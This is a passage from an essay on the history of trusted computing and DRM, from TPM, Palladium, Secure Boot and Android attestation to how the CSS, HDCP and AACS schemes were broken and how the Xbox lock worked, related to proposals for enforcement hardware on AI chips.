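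In August 2013 the newspaper site Zeit Online reported that internal papers from Germany's economics ministry described this form of trusted computing as "unacceptable" for the federal administration and operators of critical infrastructure. The country's information security agency responded that it was investigating the use of Windows 8 with TPM 2.0, according to Redmondmag's *German Agency Sees Security Issues with Windows 8 and TPM 2.0* (2013).

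### Owner Override

In 2003 Schoen proposed Owner Override, a way to keep attestation while leaving the owner in control. Someone physically at the computer with the owner's credentials could tell the chip to report any software state, even one the computer was not in. A virus or remote intruder could not do this, so a normal report would show either that the software was unchanged or that the owner had deliberately reported it as unchanged.

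Suppose a bank knows what a customer's software should look like, and a chip in her computer reports what is running. If a virus alters the software, the report will change and the bank can stop a payment. But if the customer installs a different browser, she can tell the chip to report the old one, and the bank will not know. The table, based on Schoen's comparison, shows what letting owners override the report would change.

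| Event | Ordinary PC | With attestation | With attestation and Owner Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| A virus alters a customer's software | The bank can't reliably tell | The bank can tell | The bank can tell |
| An employee alters software on a company PC | The company can't reliably tell | The company can tell | The company can tell |
| A customer switches browsers | The bank can't reliably tell | The bank can tell and refuse service | The bank can't reliably tell |
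| A film buyer replaces the approved player | The studio can't reliably tell | The studio can tell and withhold the film | The studio can't reliably tell |
| A player alters a game to cheat | The other players can't reliably tell | The game's server can tell | The server can't reliably tell |

The company in the second row can still control its employees because it owns the computers and holds the credentials.

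Schoen admitted that Owner Override had drawbacks. It would not stop cheating in online games, which most players would like to prevent. It would also rule out some kinds of distributed computing, in which a project sends work to many people's machines. SETI@home, for example, used volunteers' PCs to search radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life. Ordinary attestation would let such a project check that volunteers had not altered its program to return false results or read confidential data, but with Owner Override it would have to trust them. Security policies that protect users from their own mistakes would also remain hard to enforce. Schoen thought this was acceptable because owners would not lose anything their ordinary PCs could already do.

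Companies in the Trusted Computing Group also objected that a firm might share trade secrets with a supplier under a contract and want the supplier's computers to enforce its terms. If the supplier could override the reports, the firm could rely less on the supplier's promise. Schoen thought the market for this use was mostly speculative, but in 2004 he suggested alternatives. The owner could receive a copy of the chip's signing key, which would have the same effect as Owner Override. Or the group could remove attestation and rely on sealed storage. A program could then prove its identity to someone who trusted the owner by showing that it could unseal a secret the owner had given it.

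He also suggested making attestations slow to check. The chip would add a random number to the register values before signing them but would not send that number to the other party, who would have to find it by trial and error. If each check took an hour of computing, a firm could check fifty of a supplier's machines in about two days, while a service with ten million customers would need more than 1,100 years to check each of them once. Schoen worried that a checker could speed up the search by using many computers, so he proposed puzzles whose steps have to be done in sequence. A large service could still give each customer's report to a different computer, but it would have to pay for all of them.

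Another idea was to let only certain registered organisations verify a particular chip's reports. A parent company could then check its subsidiary's computers without giving a software publisher the same ability. Schoen had not worked out how to do this.

### Rules that bind the owner

A device with Owner Override can't enforce rules against its owner. If a studio sends a film to any computer that reports the approved player, an owner can make the computer report that player while running a program that copies films. The studio then has to trust the owner. The same applies to a device that checks instructions itself. A DNA synthesiser can't stop its owner from making dangerous sequences if the owner can tell it to treat any sequence as approved.

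Enforcement hardware therefore needs the property that Schoen wanted to remove, whether it is used for the provable contracts that Tegmark and Omohundro propose or in AI chips that need permission to run. A government cannot verify that a company's chips are running an approved program if the company can choose what the chips report.

The property is unnecessary when the owner is trustworthy and the danger comes from someone else. A laboratory that wants to stop a rogue employee from making a virus could use a synthesiser with Owner Override, as long as the employee didn't have the laboratory's credentials. The property is needed if the laboratory itself, or whoever holds its credentials, might break the rules.

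A ban on making dangerous viruses is easier to justify than a limit on copying films because, like the odometer, it protects people other than the owner. But Anderson's objection still applies, because he worried about who could change the rules later, and the censorship he feared also began with an order that few people would oppose. Schoen's proposed registered verifiers might help with part of this, since a safety inspector could check a chip's reports without every software company being able to do so. A state may still refuse if the inspector answers to a foreign government, as Germany's position on its own computers suggests.

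Hardware that resists its owner is also hard to build. Safford argued that the TPM's weakness against its owner was evidence that its designers had not intended it for DRM. They had designed it to resist attacks by outside software, and IBM's version sat on a small board that the owner could unplug. Protecting a device from someone with physical access to it, he wrote, was a much harder problem.

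## What became of Palladium and the TPM

Microsoft never shipped most of Palladium. Windows Vista, released to businesses in November 2006 and to the public in January 2007, included one main piece of it, the disk encryption program BitLocker, which checked the startup files. Vista did not include the Nexus or the protected programs it was supposed to run.

The plan shrank in stages. In June 2003, soon after Microsoft first demonstrated the system, Directions on Microsoft (2003) doubted that it would be ready for the next version of Windows, code-named Longhorn and then due in late 2005. In May 2004 Microsoft announced a redesign. Cherry (2004), an analyst at the same firm, wrote in *NGSCB* that Microsoft had never fully developed the original and that little was known about its replacement. Microsoft promised an update by the end of the year but didn't give one. According to IT World Canada,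 two sessions on NGSCB appeared in the preliminary programme for Microsoft's hardware conference in April 2005 but not in the final one. Greg Sullivan, a Windows product manager, said at the conference that the startup check was "the first manifestation of the grand NGSCB plan" and that the rest might follow over time.

### Why Microsoft cut the plan

The best-documented explanation is that software companies would have had to rewrite their programs to get the new protection, adding a separate part that ran under the Nexus. "We initially required a lot of application rewrite," Microsoft's Mario Juarez told Fisher (2004), in *Microsoft Modifying Palladium*, and some software companies had asked for changes. InternetNews' *Gartner Hails 'Palladium' Modification* reported a technical explanation from Martin Reynolds, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, that existing programs couldn't use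 the protected partition without major changes because Microsoft had designed it to run alongside any operating system and had developed it apart from Windows.

Microsoft had some reason to prefer this explanation, since it was less embarrassing to admit that customers found the system too much work than that they didn't trust the company. But Microsoft spent the following months trying to make the system easier for programmers to use, which fits the explanation.

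The need to rewrite programs doesn't fully explain the second cut, though, because the redesign was meant to fix that problem. Hardware probably mattered more by then. NGSCB needed changes to the processor, the chipset and the graphics card, and a news report of April 2005 attributed the latest retreat to worries about cost and hardware requirements. Two years earlier, Directions on Microsoft had warned that manufacturers might not do the work because they couldn't be sure that customers wanted the result. Software companies likewise had little reason to rewrite programs for PCs that nobody owned yet, and customers had little reason to buy the PCs without the programs.

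The evidence that public opposition killed the plan is weaker. Opposition was widespread, and by 2003 some businesses feared that NGSCB would give Microsoft too much power over them. The change of name also suggests that Microsoft felt the criticism. But the April 2005 report said that some of these fears had eased as Microsoft revised the design, and none of the Microsoft managers who explained the cuts mentioned such fears. Opposition may have made customers less keen and manufacturers therefore more cautious, but nobody seems to have measured this.

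It is unclear whether delays to Windows explain what happened to NGSCB. Longhorn slipped from late 2005 to late 2006, which gave the NGSCB team an extra year. But Microsoft was also dropping features to avoid further delays, including a new file storage system cut in August 2004, and an unfinished security project was an obvious candidate to cut.

Microsoft's decision to keep disk encryption also doesn't show whether practical difficulties or criticism led it to drop the rest of Palladium. Disk encryption works underneath other programs, so nobody had to rewrite them, and it needed only a TPM, which manufacturers were already selling. It was also the use critics objected to least.

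### The hardware that survived

Jim Allchin, who ran Windows development, explained the appeal of disk encryption with the example of a laptop left in a taxi: whoever found it would not be able to get at the data. IBM and Hewlett-Packard were already selling business PCs with TPMs, which customers could use to encrypt e-mail and parts of the disk.

BitLocker is designed to protect the computer's owner, whereas film studios use DRM to keep decryption keys from their customers. When someone turns BitLocker on, Windows produces a 48-digit recovery key, and anyone who has it can unlock the disk even after the startup files have changed.

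TPMs spread from business laptops to nearly all PCs with little argument. From July 2016, Microsoft required manufacturers to put a TPM 2.0 in new Windows 10 computers. A form of the Nexus idea also came back in 2015, when business editions of Windows 10 became able to keep login secrets in a protected area that the main operating system can't read. This protects a company's passwords from intruders without requiring programmers to rewrite their applications.

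Secure Boot caused much more trouble, because it can stop a computer from starting. In 2011 Microsoft said that PCs sold with the Windows 8 logo would have to ship with Secure Boot switched on. Matthew Garrett, a Linux developer at Red Hat, pointed out that a PC containing only Microsoft's and the manufacturer's keys would refuse to start an ordinary copy of Linux. The Free Software Foundation organised a petition.

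Microsoft's certification rules required PCs with Intel-type processors to let a person at the machine turn Secure Boot off or enrol their own keys, but required manufacturers to prevent both on machines with ARM processors, the type used in phones and tablets. Owners of tablets running Windows RT, the 2012 version of Windows for ARM, therefore couldn't install another operating system. The tablets sold badly, mostly for lack of programs, and Microsoft soon abandoned Windows RT.

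The rule for ordinary PCs resembles Schoen's Owner Override, since the owner can change the list of approved software but a remote intruder can't. It is weaker in that the owner can't hide a change from a server that requests an attestation, because the TPM records whether Secure Boot is on and which keys it uses.

Most Linux distributors decided not to ask their users to change firmware settings. Fedora, which Red Hat sponsors, paid a $99 fee so that Microsoft would sign a small program that starts Linux, and others did much the same. Linux therefore starts on most PCs, but usually with a signature from Microsoft, a competitor. In 2015 Microsoft stopped requiring manufacturers of Windows 10 desktop PCs to let users turn Secure Boot off. The certificates Microsoft issued in 2011 expire during 2026, so it has had to distribute new ones to PCs already in use.

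Windows 11, released in October 2021, officially requires a TPM 2.0 and a PC capable of Secure Boot. This requirement and a list of approved processors excluded many computers that still worked, and critics complained mainly about the waste. The consumer group US PIRG estimated that up to 400 million PCs could not upgrade when free support for Windows 10 ended in October 2025. Yet the requirement is easy to avoid. Only the installer checks for the chip, and nobody outside the computer receives a report. Microsoft published a setting that accepts the older TPM 1.2, and free tools remove the check.

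### Attestation on phones, in browsers and in games

Remote attestation came back on phones first. An Android app can use Google's Play Integrity service to check whether it is running on a Google-certified phone with an unmodified system. Google sends a signed verdict, and the app's developer decides what to do with it. Banks and game companies commonly refuse phones that fail. Since 2025, the main checks on newer versions of Android have relied on keys held in the phone's hardware, which makes the verdict harder to fake.

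The objections come mostly from people who replace the phone's software. GrapheneOS is a version of Android designed to be more secure than the standard one, but Google hasn't certified it, so some banking apps won't run on it. Its developers complain that a certified phone can pass the ordinary check even after years without security updates. They want app developers to use Android's own hardware attestation instead, which would let a bank add GrapheneOS to the systems it accepts. A few have done so, but each of the others would have to be persuaded separately, much as Schoen predicted for unusual software.

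In 2023 four Google engineers proposed a similar system for websites, called Web Environment Integrity. A website could ask the browser for a signed token describing the device and its software, to help detect bots, advertising fraud and cheating. The engineers knew that sites might use this to exclude unfamiliar browsers. They suggested withholding the token on a small share of requests, so that any site requiring one would turn away some ordinary visitors.

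Mozilla, which makes Firefox, opposed the proposal, as did the makers of Brave and Vivaldi, two browsers built on Google's browser code. Google dropped it in November 2023 and said it would test a narrower version for web pages shown inside Android apps. Apple had already added a related system, Private Access Tokens, to its phones and computers in 2022. If Apple vouches for a device, a website can skip the puzzle it uses to tell people from bots. Apple's tokens reveal less than Google's would have, and they attracted far less protest.

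Game companies have gone furthest in requiring these features on PCs. In 2021 Riot Games began requiring a TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot for people who play *Valorant* on Windows 11. *Battlefield 6* required Secure Boot in 2025, and *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* required both. Activision, the publisher of *Call of Duty*, also introduced remote attestation, in which a server checks the settings, so a cheater can't skip the check just by altering the game. Some players object to changing firmware settings for a game, and people who play on Linux can't play these games. Anderson had listed preventing cheating among the possible uses of trusted computing, and Schoen had conceded that most players would want it.

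### Google's checks on Android developers

Google's latest restriction, developer verification, has the phone check who made an app before installing it, so any refusal happens on the phone itself. Play Integrity instead sends a report about the phone to someone else.

Android has always let people sideload apps, meaning install them from outside Google's store. Google announced in August 2025 that developers would have to register even if they never used its store. Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) says the purpose is to stop people from hiding behind anonymity to distribute harmful apps. Developers must provide a government identity document, pay 25 dollars and register the name and signing key of each app. The phone checks that an app's name and signature match a registered developer. A match doesn't show that the app is safe, as IlSoftware.it's *Android e sideloading* (2026)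 points out.

The rules took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. They apply so far to seven app stores, including those of Google, Samsung and Xiaomi, and downloading an app directly from a website works as before for now. From January 2027 Google will extend the checks to every country and then, over several months, to every source of apps, according to Help Net Security's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026). Google expects the system to be fully working by 1 March, according to UA.News' *Google to verify Android app developers worldwide from January 2027*. The system covers certified devices, which make up more than 95 percent of Android devices outside China, by one count in The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

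Google has left some ways around the check. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without paying or showing identification. Anyone with a computer can install an unregistered app over a cable using a developer's tool. Users can also install one directly on the phone through an "advanced flow" that includes several warnings and a 24-hour wait. The wait is meant to hinder scammers who pressure people over the phone into installing something. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) describes the friction as deliberate.

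More than 40 organisations signed an open letter against the plan in February 2026, according to TechRadar's *Proton, Tor, AdGuard among 40+ asking Google* (2026). They argued that Google was extending its control to places where it had "no legitimate operational role". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, one of the signatories, noted that Google was then fighting a court order to stop punishing developers who used competing app stores, and feared that registration would give Google another way to protect its monopoly. A petition had more than 318,500 signatures when Cybernews published *Google faces backlash over Android lockdown plans*.

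The campaign site Keep Android Open points out that Google delivers the advanced flow through Play Services, which it updates separately from the operating system. Google could therefore restrict or remove the flow later without asking anyone. This is close to Anderson's old worry about who can change the rules after people have come to depend on a system. The site also claims that the change "irrevocably blocks" people's right to run the software they choose, which is too strong while the flow exists.

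Google replies that registered apps already account for over 99 percent of installations. That figure is a poor measure of how many apps are unregistered, because a few very popular apps make up a large share of installations. Thousands of small apps could disappear from ordinary use without changing the percentage much.

### Five of Anderson's forecasts

In his August 2003 FAQ, Anderson made several predictions that can now be checked. He hedged most of them, and Microsoft later largely abandoned the design he was writing about.

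He thought that by 2008 people might find it intolerable to turn trusted computing off. But in 2008 BitLocker came only with the more expensive editions of Vista, and owners who ignored their TPMs lost almost nothing. The forecast fits today's phones better, since an owner who replaces Android may lose a banking app or contactless payment.

He expected the security chip to move into the main processor within a few years. The move happened, but it took about a decade. Intel and AMD built TPM functions into their processors in the 2010s, and in 2020 Microsoft announced Pluton, a security processor on the same chip as the main processor.

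Anderson also correctly expected attackers to break early versions by reading the signals between the chip and the processor. In 2019 a researcher recovered a BitLocker key from a laptop this way with cheap equipment, and in 2024 another did it in under a minute with a device that cost less than ten dollars. Such an attack would harm the laptop's owner, whereas he had mostly been thinking of owners attacking a studio's files.

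The forecast he considered most important for Microsoft's profits was that trusted computing would lock documents to one company's software. This was mostly wrong. Microsoft published its Office document format, which became an international standard in 2008, and rival programs can open Office files. Companies can still restrict individual documents to approved programs and people, and a rival program may fail to open those, but few people encounter such restrictions at home.

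Finally, he expected the cost of evaluations and certificates to shut out free software. He was partly right. Fedora's signature cost only 99 dollars, and everyone could use the result. But owners who modify the signed parts of Linux must enrol their own keys or turn Secure Boot off. Windows RT devices excluded Linux completely, and some apps block GrapheneOS because it lacks approval, regardless of how secure it is.

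### Which uses spread

Uses of trusted computing that protect the owner, such as disk encryption and guarding passwords, spread with little argument. The loudest complaint about them was the cost of replacing old computers to run Windows 11. Uses that report on the owner or overrule the owner's choice of software nearly always met organised resistance. Some spread anyway, usually where one company controlled the platform.

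The two web proposals make the clearest comparison, though an imperfect one because Apple's tokens also did less. Apple makes the device, the operating system and the browser, so it needed nobody's agreement on its own side. Google needed websites and other browser makers to accept Web Environment Integrity, and the browser makers could refuse. Chrome had roughly two thirds of the browser market when Google gave up on the proposal, but that was not enough. On Android, by contrast, Google decides which phones are certified, and manufacturers that want its store have to accept its terms.

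Online games don't fit the pattern so well. Activision doesn't control Windows, and PC owners have plenty of other games to play, yet it got its players to accept attestation. Its control of the servers helps, but many players also want the checks because they are tired of losing to cheaters, and attestation on one player's machine protects the others.

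## Disc and cable encryption: secret keys in every player

Film studios began selling DVDs in 1997, five years before the public heard of Palladium, so they had to protect their films without trusted computing. They encrypted the discs, and manufacturers built the decryption keys into the players. The scheme depended on keeping those keys secret from the players' owners in millions of homes.

In *DVD Encryption Broken*, the cryptographer Schneier (1999) argued that software players could not keep their keys secret. A computer has to decrypt a film to show it, so at some point the film and the key are both in the computer, where a skilled owner can find them. Companies that wrote software players were supposed to disguise the code that handled the keys, but Schneier thought this only delayed attackers by a couple of weeks. Sealed hardware would stop this kind of attack, but he considered tamperproof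 hardware "largely a myth".

Even if some owner will eventually find a key, the designer can limit what that key opens and plan how to recover. The industry tried to do this three times, first for DVDs, then for video cables, then for high-definition discs.

### DVDs and the Content Scramble System

Consumer electronics and computer companies developed the Content Scramble System (CSS) for the studios in 1996. Each disc has a disc key, which decrypts a second key that decrypts the film. The disc carries 409 copies of its disc key, each encrypted with a different player key, and a player tries its own keys on the copies until one works. Manufacturers paid an administrative fee for player keys and had to keep them confidential, according to the US appeals court opinion in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (Newman, 2001).

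CSS had 409 player keys for millions of players, so many players had to share them. According to Independent Security Evaluators' *Content Protection for Optical Media* (2005), every player of a given model got the same keys. Schneier called this kind of arrangement a global secret, because anyone who gets one player key can decrypt every DVD.

CSS keys were also short, at 40 bits. That allows about 1.1 trillion keys, and a computer testing a million a second could try them all in less than 13 days. According to *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (Stevenson, 1999), the designers chose this length to comply with US export rules. Frank Stevenson also found that the cipher was much weaker than its short keys implied. On an ordinary PC, he could work out a disc's key in under 18 seconds without knowing any player key. CSS would therefore have failed even if manufacturers had stored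 the player keys perfectly in hardware.

The designers had invented their own cipher and shown it only to licensed companies, so outside cryptographers could not find its flaws before the studios used it on their films. Somebody posted the cipher to a public mailing list in October 1999, and Stevenson published his first attack the same month. Schneier advised using published methods that other people had already tried to break.

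In September 1999, Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online took apart a licensed software player for Windows and extracted its keys. Johansen used them to write DeCSS, a program that copies a film from a DVD to a hard drive without the encryption. The court record suggests he was trying to make a player for Linux, which had no licensed player. By the end of the year, hundreds of websites had posted DeCSS. The film studios sent letters demanding its removal, but some sites refused. The studios later won a lawsuit against one publisher, but other copies continued to circulate.

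CSS let the studios respond to a leaked player key by leaving its copy of the disc key off new discs. Players with that key could then no longer open new discs, but neither could those of honest customers who had bought the same model. Too many keys soon leaked for this to work anyway. Stevenson (1999), in *More on CSS*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, reported a "deluge" of player keys shortly after he published one of his attacks, and his 18-second method didn't need a player key. A stronger cipher would have made new discs unplayable on every DVD player already sold. The industry kept CSS, and DVDs have been easy to copy ever since. VideoLAN, the project behind the free VLC player, was still updating its DVD decryption library in July 2026.

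### HDCP and the forty keys

Disc encryption does not protect the film on the cable to the screen. Schneier mentioned in 1999 that the industry wanted to extend encryption to the monitor. High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel developed, encrypts the video between a player or PC and a display.

Any player has to be able to agree on a key with any screen, even if the two have never been connected before and the owner does nothing except plug in the cable. Standard public-key cryptography can do this, but Intel's designers wanted a circuit of fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the basic building blocks of a chip, so they invented a method that needed less circuitry. *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, by Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, showed how to break that method in 2001.

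Each device has a public number, which it sends to anyone who asks, and a set of private numbers. The table shows a toy version with four devices.

| Device | Public number | Private numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Player A | 1100 | 47, 55, 65, 57 |
| Screen B | 0011 | 48, 74, 57, 33 |
| Player C | 1010 | 19, 93, 40, 65 |
| Screen D | 0101 | 76, 36, 82, 25 |

When player A and screen B connect, they exchange their public numbers, 1100 and 0011. B's public number has ones in the third and fourth places, so A adds its third and fourth private numbers, 65 + 57, and gets 122. A's has ones in the first and second places, so B adds its first and second private numbers, 48 + 74, and also gets 122. Both use 122 as their shared key. Someone listening on the cable sees only the two public numbers.

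The sums agree because a licensing authority calculated all the private numbers from one secret table that reads the same across and down. In this example, its rows are (12, 35, 7, 41), (35, 20, 58, 16), (7, 58, 33, 24) and (41, 16, 24, 9). The authority calculates a device's private numbers by adding the rows marked by 1s in its public number, so A gets the first row plus the second.

Anyone who has extracted the private numbers of A, B and C can also calculate D's without access to D. Adding the public numbers of A and B place by place and subtracting C's gives 0101, which is D's public number. The same arithmetic works for the private numbers. D's first is 47 + 48 − 19 = 76, its second is 55 + 74 − 93 = 36, and the others follow in the same way.

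Each HDCP device has a public number of 40 binary digits, half of them ones, and 40 private numbers of 56 bits each. The secret table has 40 rows, so 40 devices with suitably different public numbers provide enough equations to reconstruct it or an equivalent one. Crosby and his co-authors tested how often randomly chosen devices would suffice. Forty devices were enough about 30 percent of the time, 44 devices 94 percent and 50 devices 99.9 percent. Every device reveals its public number, so an attacker can check a collection before opening any of the devices. The final calculation takes a desktop computer a few seconds.

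An attacker with the table can decrypt the video on any HDCP cable and impersonate any device. HDCP's blacklist of compromised public numbers doesn't help, because the attacker can make new devices whose numbers aren't on it. Crosby and colleagues showed that having the authority sign each public number would prevent these forgeries but not eavesdropping or copies of genuine devices.

An attacker did not necessarily have to break open 40 devices to get enough keys. A manufacturer could license 10,000 sets for 16,000 dollars, or 1.60 dollars each, so 40 sets were worth about 64 dollars. In effect, every licensee bought enough keys to work out the authority's master secret.

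Rolf Blom had already published a very similar scheme in the early 1980s and recognised that users could pool their keys to break it. In an earlier note, Crosby had suggested several repairs, including using a calculation other than a simple sum and issuing at most 39 public numbers in total, one fewer than an attacker needs. But under that limit, all the world's HDCP devices would have shared 39 identities, and blacklisting one could have blanked millions of screens.

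The 2001 paper seemed to have changed nothing in Hollywood's plans, according to CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better*, a blog post written about five years later. In 2010 somebody posted the HDCP master key on a public website. Intel confirmed that the key was genuine and could authenticate a device, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*.

The immediate damage was probably small. Schneier, in *Master HDCP Key Cracked*, passed on the view that using the key would take custom hardware, so black-market manufacturers were a bigger threat to the studios than another DeCSS. By 2010, people who wanted to copy films could also decrypt the discs directly, which was easier than recording from a cable. A second version of HDCP replaced the sums with standard cryptography, but it too got little outside scrutiny. A cryptographer looked for a serious independent review before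 writing *Reposted* (2012), a blog post analysing the new version, and found none.

### AACS and revocation

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which protects Blu-ray discs and their failed rival HD DVD, avoided most of these mistakes. Its designers published the specification in 2005 and used AES, a well-tested standard cipher, with 128-bit keys. They also gave each player its own set of keys, so the licensing body could cut off one player without affecting the others.

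Cutting off one player is hard because a disc can't identify the player reading it. The disc must already contain data that lets every allowed player recover the disc's key using its factory-installed keys, but doesn't let revoked players do so. The simplest method would be to encrypt the disc's key separately for each allowed player. For a billion players, at 16 bytes each, this would take 16 gigabytes, about two thirds of a single-layer Blu-ray disc.

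AACS uses a method from *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001). Eight players, for example, can be arranged like a knockout tournament bracket, so that 1 and 2 form a pair, 1 to 4 form a half, and so on. The disc carries copies of its key, each encrypted for all the players in one part of the bracket except those in a smaller part of it. Revoking player 3 takes only one copy, for everyone except 3. Revoking players 3 and 8 takes two, one for 1 to 4 except 3 and one for 5 to 8 except 8.

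Each player must be able to calculate the key of every group it belongs to and of no other group. With a billion players, each one belongs to about four billion groups, which means far too many keys to store. The licensing body instead starts with a random number for the whole bracket and puts it through a one-way function to get a number for each half. It repeats this for the quarters and so on down to the individual players. The number for player 3 then gives the key for "everyone except 3". Anyone with the number for one part of the bracket can calculate the numbers inside that part, but can't work backwards.

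A player receives only the numbers for the parts it is not in. Player 5 gets the numbers for players 1 to 4, for 7 and 8, and for 6. From the number for 1 to 4, it can calculate the number for 3 and 4, then the number for 3, and so the key for "everyone except 3". Player 3 gets the numbers for 5 to 8, for 1 and 2, and for 4, and cannot calculate its own number from any of them.

Player 5 needs three numbers for the whole bracket. The licensing body repeats the process with a separate random number for each half and each pair, which adds two numbers for player 5's half and one for its pair. A final key covers the case where nobody is revoked, bringing the total to seven. With N players, each player stores ½(log₂N)² + ½log₂N + 1 keys. For 2³⁰ players, a little over a billion, log₂N is 30, so each player stores 450 + 15 + 1 = 466 keys, or about 7.5 kilobytes.

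Revoking r players takes at most 2r − 1 encrypted copies of the disc's key, however many players exist. Revoking 1,000 players takes at most 1,999 copies, or about 32 kilobytes, and the inventors' simulations suggest an average of about 1,250 copies. The table compares this with two simpler methods. In the complete subtree method, the disc can address only whole branches of the bracket.

| Method | Encrypted copies on the disc | Keys in each player |
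|---|---|---|
| One copy for each player | About 1.07 billion | 1 |
| Complete subtree | At most about 20,000 | 31 |
| Subset difference | At most 1,999 | 466 |

DVD Audio, a music format, reserved 3 megabytes for revoking players, and its existing method could revoke about 10,000 of them. Naor and colleagues calculated that their method could revoke 250,000 in the same space. They also showed that the revoked players could not open a new disc even by pooling all their keys. In HDCP, which encrypts video sent over cables, the pooled keys of forty devices were enough to decrypt everything.

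AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2019), the official specification, uses a subset-difference tree, but the licensing body apparently compromised by not putting all players in one big bracket. According to a reader's comment on CITP's *AACS* (2007), another Princeton blog post, it used 512 separate brackets of about four million players each, which cut the storage in each player to 253 keys. As long as no player in a bracket is revoked, all the players in it use the same group key.

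### The leaks of 2007

A year before the first AACS discs went on sale, Independent Security Evaluators, a consultancy, warned that revocation would not be enough. The licensing body would first have to know which player to revoke. AACS had a tracing scheme for this, in which different players decrypted slightly different versions of a few one-second segments of the film. But the consultants calculated that pirates would have to copy four to six films on the same player before anyone could identify it, and they could buy a new player before then. Once someone had broken one player of a given model, breaking another would also be easy. The report evaluated and recommended another company's add-on to AACS, but these objections don't depend on that recommendation.

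The attackers targeted software players on ordinary PCs, as Schneier would have expected. In December 2006 an anonymous programmer called muslix64 released a program that could decrypt HD DVDs for anyone who supplied the keys. Owners found film keys in the memory of PCs running licensed players, and by January a website was collecting them. In February 2007 someone on a hobbyists' forum published a group key that worked on every AACS disc released up to then. Although each player had its own keys, the group key was again a shared secret, and it didn't reveal whose PC it came from.

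The licensing body tried to suppress the number by sending legal notices to websites that published it. Administrators at the news-sharing site Digg began removing posts that mentioned it, but gave up when users responded by posting it many more times. Wikipedia's administrators also tried to keep it out and later relented. The studios had faced the same problem with the DeCSS program, but this number was only 32 characters long, so anyone could copy it by hand.

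Revocation worked better at first. In April 2007 the licensing body announced that it had revoked the keys of PowerDVD and WinDVD, the two main software players. Their makers released free updates with new, better-hidden keys, and people who didn't install them could no longer play new films. The next set of discs, which included the *Matrix* trilogy, was due on 22 May, but SlySoft, a company that sold copying software, could decrypt them by 17 May.

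The licensing body kept changing the encrypted key data on new discs, and people kept finding ways around the changes. The table lists the versions from the first three years that have reasonably exact dates.

| Version | First discs | First known circumvention | Time it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 April 2006 | 13 February 2007 | 301 days |
| 3 | 22 May 2007 | 17 May 2007 | Broken 5 days before release |
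| 7 | 6 April 2008 | 11 April 2008 | 5 days |
| 8 | 26 August 2008 | 26 August 2008 | Less than a day |
| 9 | About 3 September 2008 | 20 March 2009 | About 198 days |
| 12 | 9 October 2008 | 6 April 2009 | 179 days |

The dates come mostly from hobbyists' posts. Some mark the publication of a key that anyone could use, and others mark the release of a commercial program that could decrypt the discs. The six months that versions 9 and 12 lasted may therefore only show how long a key took to become public, and SlySoft's customers may have kept copying discs in the meantime. SlySoft claimed that revocation didn't affect its product at all, but it never explained how the product worked.

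Six months of protection would still have been valuable. Independent Security Evaluators argued that copying does most of its financial harm in the first few weeks after a film's release, so a system that stays unbroken for a few months protects most of the money. Version 8 gave the studios no protection. The licensing body evidently thought new versions were still worth the effort, since it was issuing them as late as 2022.

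### What revocation can reach

Revocation protects only discs pressed after the key is revoked. Films that people bought in 2006 still carry the first version of the key data, so the published key still decrypts them, and the licensing body cannot change that. The consultants described how later discs could make players refuse a particular old film if pirates were selling counterfeit copies of it. But the players would also refuse genuine copies that people already owned, so the consultants advised using this method only in extreme circumstances.

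Revocation also depends on people updating their players. People who want to watch new films have a good reason to install an update, but those who copy old discs on an old player have a good reason to avoid it. Software players are easy to replace, so revoking PowerDVD and WinDVD caused fairly little trouble. A standalone player may never be online, and if a whole model turns out to be breakable, the licensing body has to choose between leaving the flaw in place and disabling the players of thousands of customers who did nothing wrong.

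Revocation works by withholding something the device will need later, which seriously limits its use in enforcement hardware. A film pirate always needs the key to the next film, but a DNA synthesiser may need nothing more from its maker after its owner disables the part that checks for dangerous sequences. Revoking its key would then do nothing, unless the machine also depended on something the maker kept supplying, such as chemicals that only an approved synthesiser could use.

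## Consoles and phones that run only signed software

A games console starts only programs that its maker has signed, so it is closer than a PC with a TPM to the devices that some AI safety researchers propose. In principle, it also avoids one weakness of DVD encryption, because it needs only the maker's public key to check signatures, and an owner who finds that key in the machine can't use it to sign programs.

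Microsoft locked the Xbox, launched in late 2001, for commercial reasons. It subsidised the console and earned its money on the games. Michael Steil's *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* (2005) lists three things the company wanted to stop people from doing: buying a cheap Xbox to run Linux, publishing software without a licence, and playing copied games. Microsoft tried to prevent all three with one lock. Steil belonged to a group of hobbyists who wanted to run Linux on the Xbox and helped to break the lock.

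### From the chip to the game

The Xbox was a PC inside, with an Intel processor and a simplified Windows kernel. A PC starts by running code from a flash memory chip, which an owner can rewrite or replace. Microsoft therefore hid the first 512 bytes of startup code inside another chip, where owners could not change them. Starting with that code, each piece of software checked the next one before running it.

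| Piece of software | What the console checks first | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden code in the chip | Nothing | |
| Boot loader | Whether its last four bytes, once decrypted, match a fixed value | The hidden code switches itself off and the processor halts |
| Windows kernel | Whether it is Microsoft's kernel | The boot loader does not start it |
| Game | Microsoft's signature, and whether the game is on the right kind of disc | The kernel does not run it |

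The chain has so many links because the first, the hidden code, had to fit in 512 bytes, which was too small for code that checks a signature. A hash of the kernel would have fit, but Microsoft would then have had to make new chips every time it changed the kernel. So the hidden code checked only a small boot loader that was never supposed to change, and the boot loader had room for a proper check of the kernel.

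Steil's group found no flaw in the signature check on games, and people who tried to guess Microsoft's signing key failed. The successful attackers bypassed the check, which they could do in many ways.

### How people broke the first Xbox

Steil sorted the 17 mistakes Microsoft made in the Xbox security system into design, implementation and policy. Most of the technical ones involve secrets kept in the wrong place, cryptography used for the wrong purpose, or steps that nobody checked.

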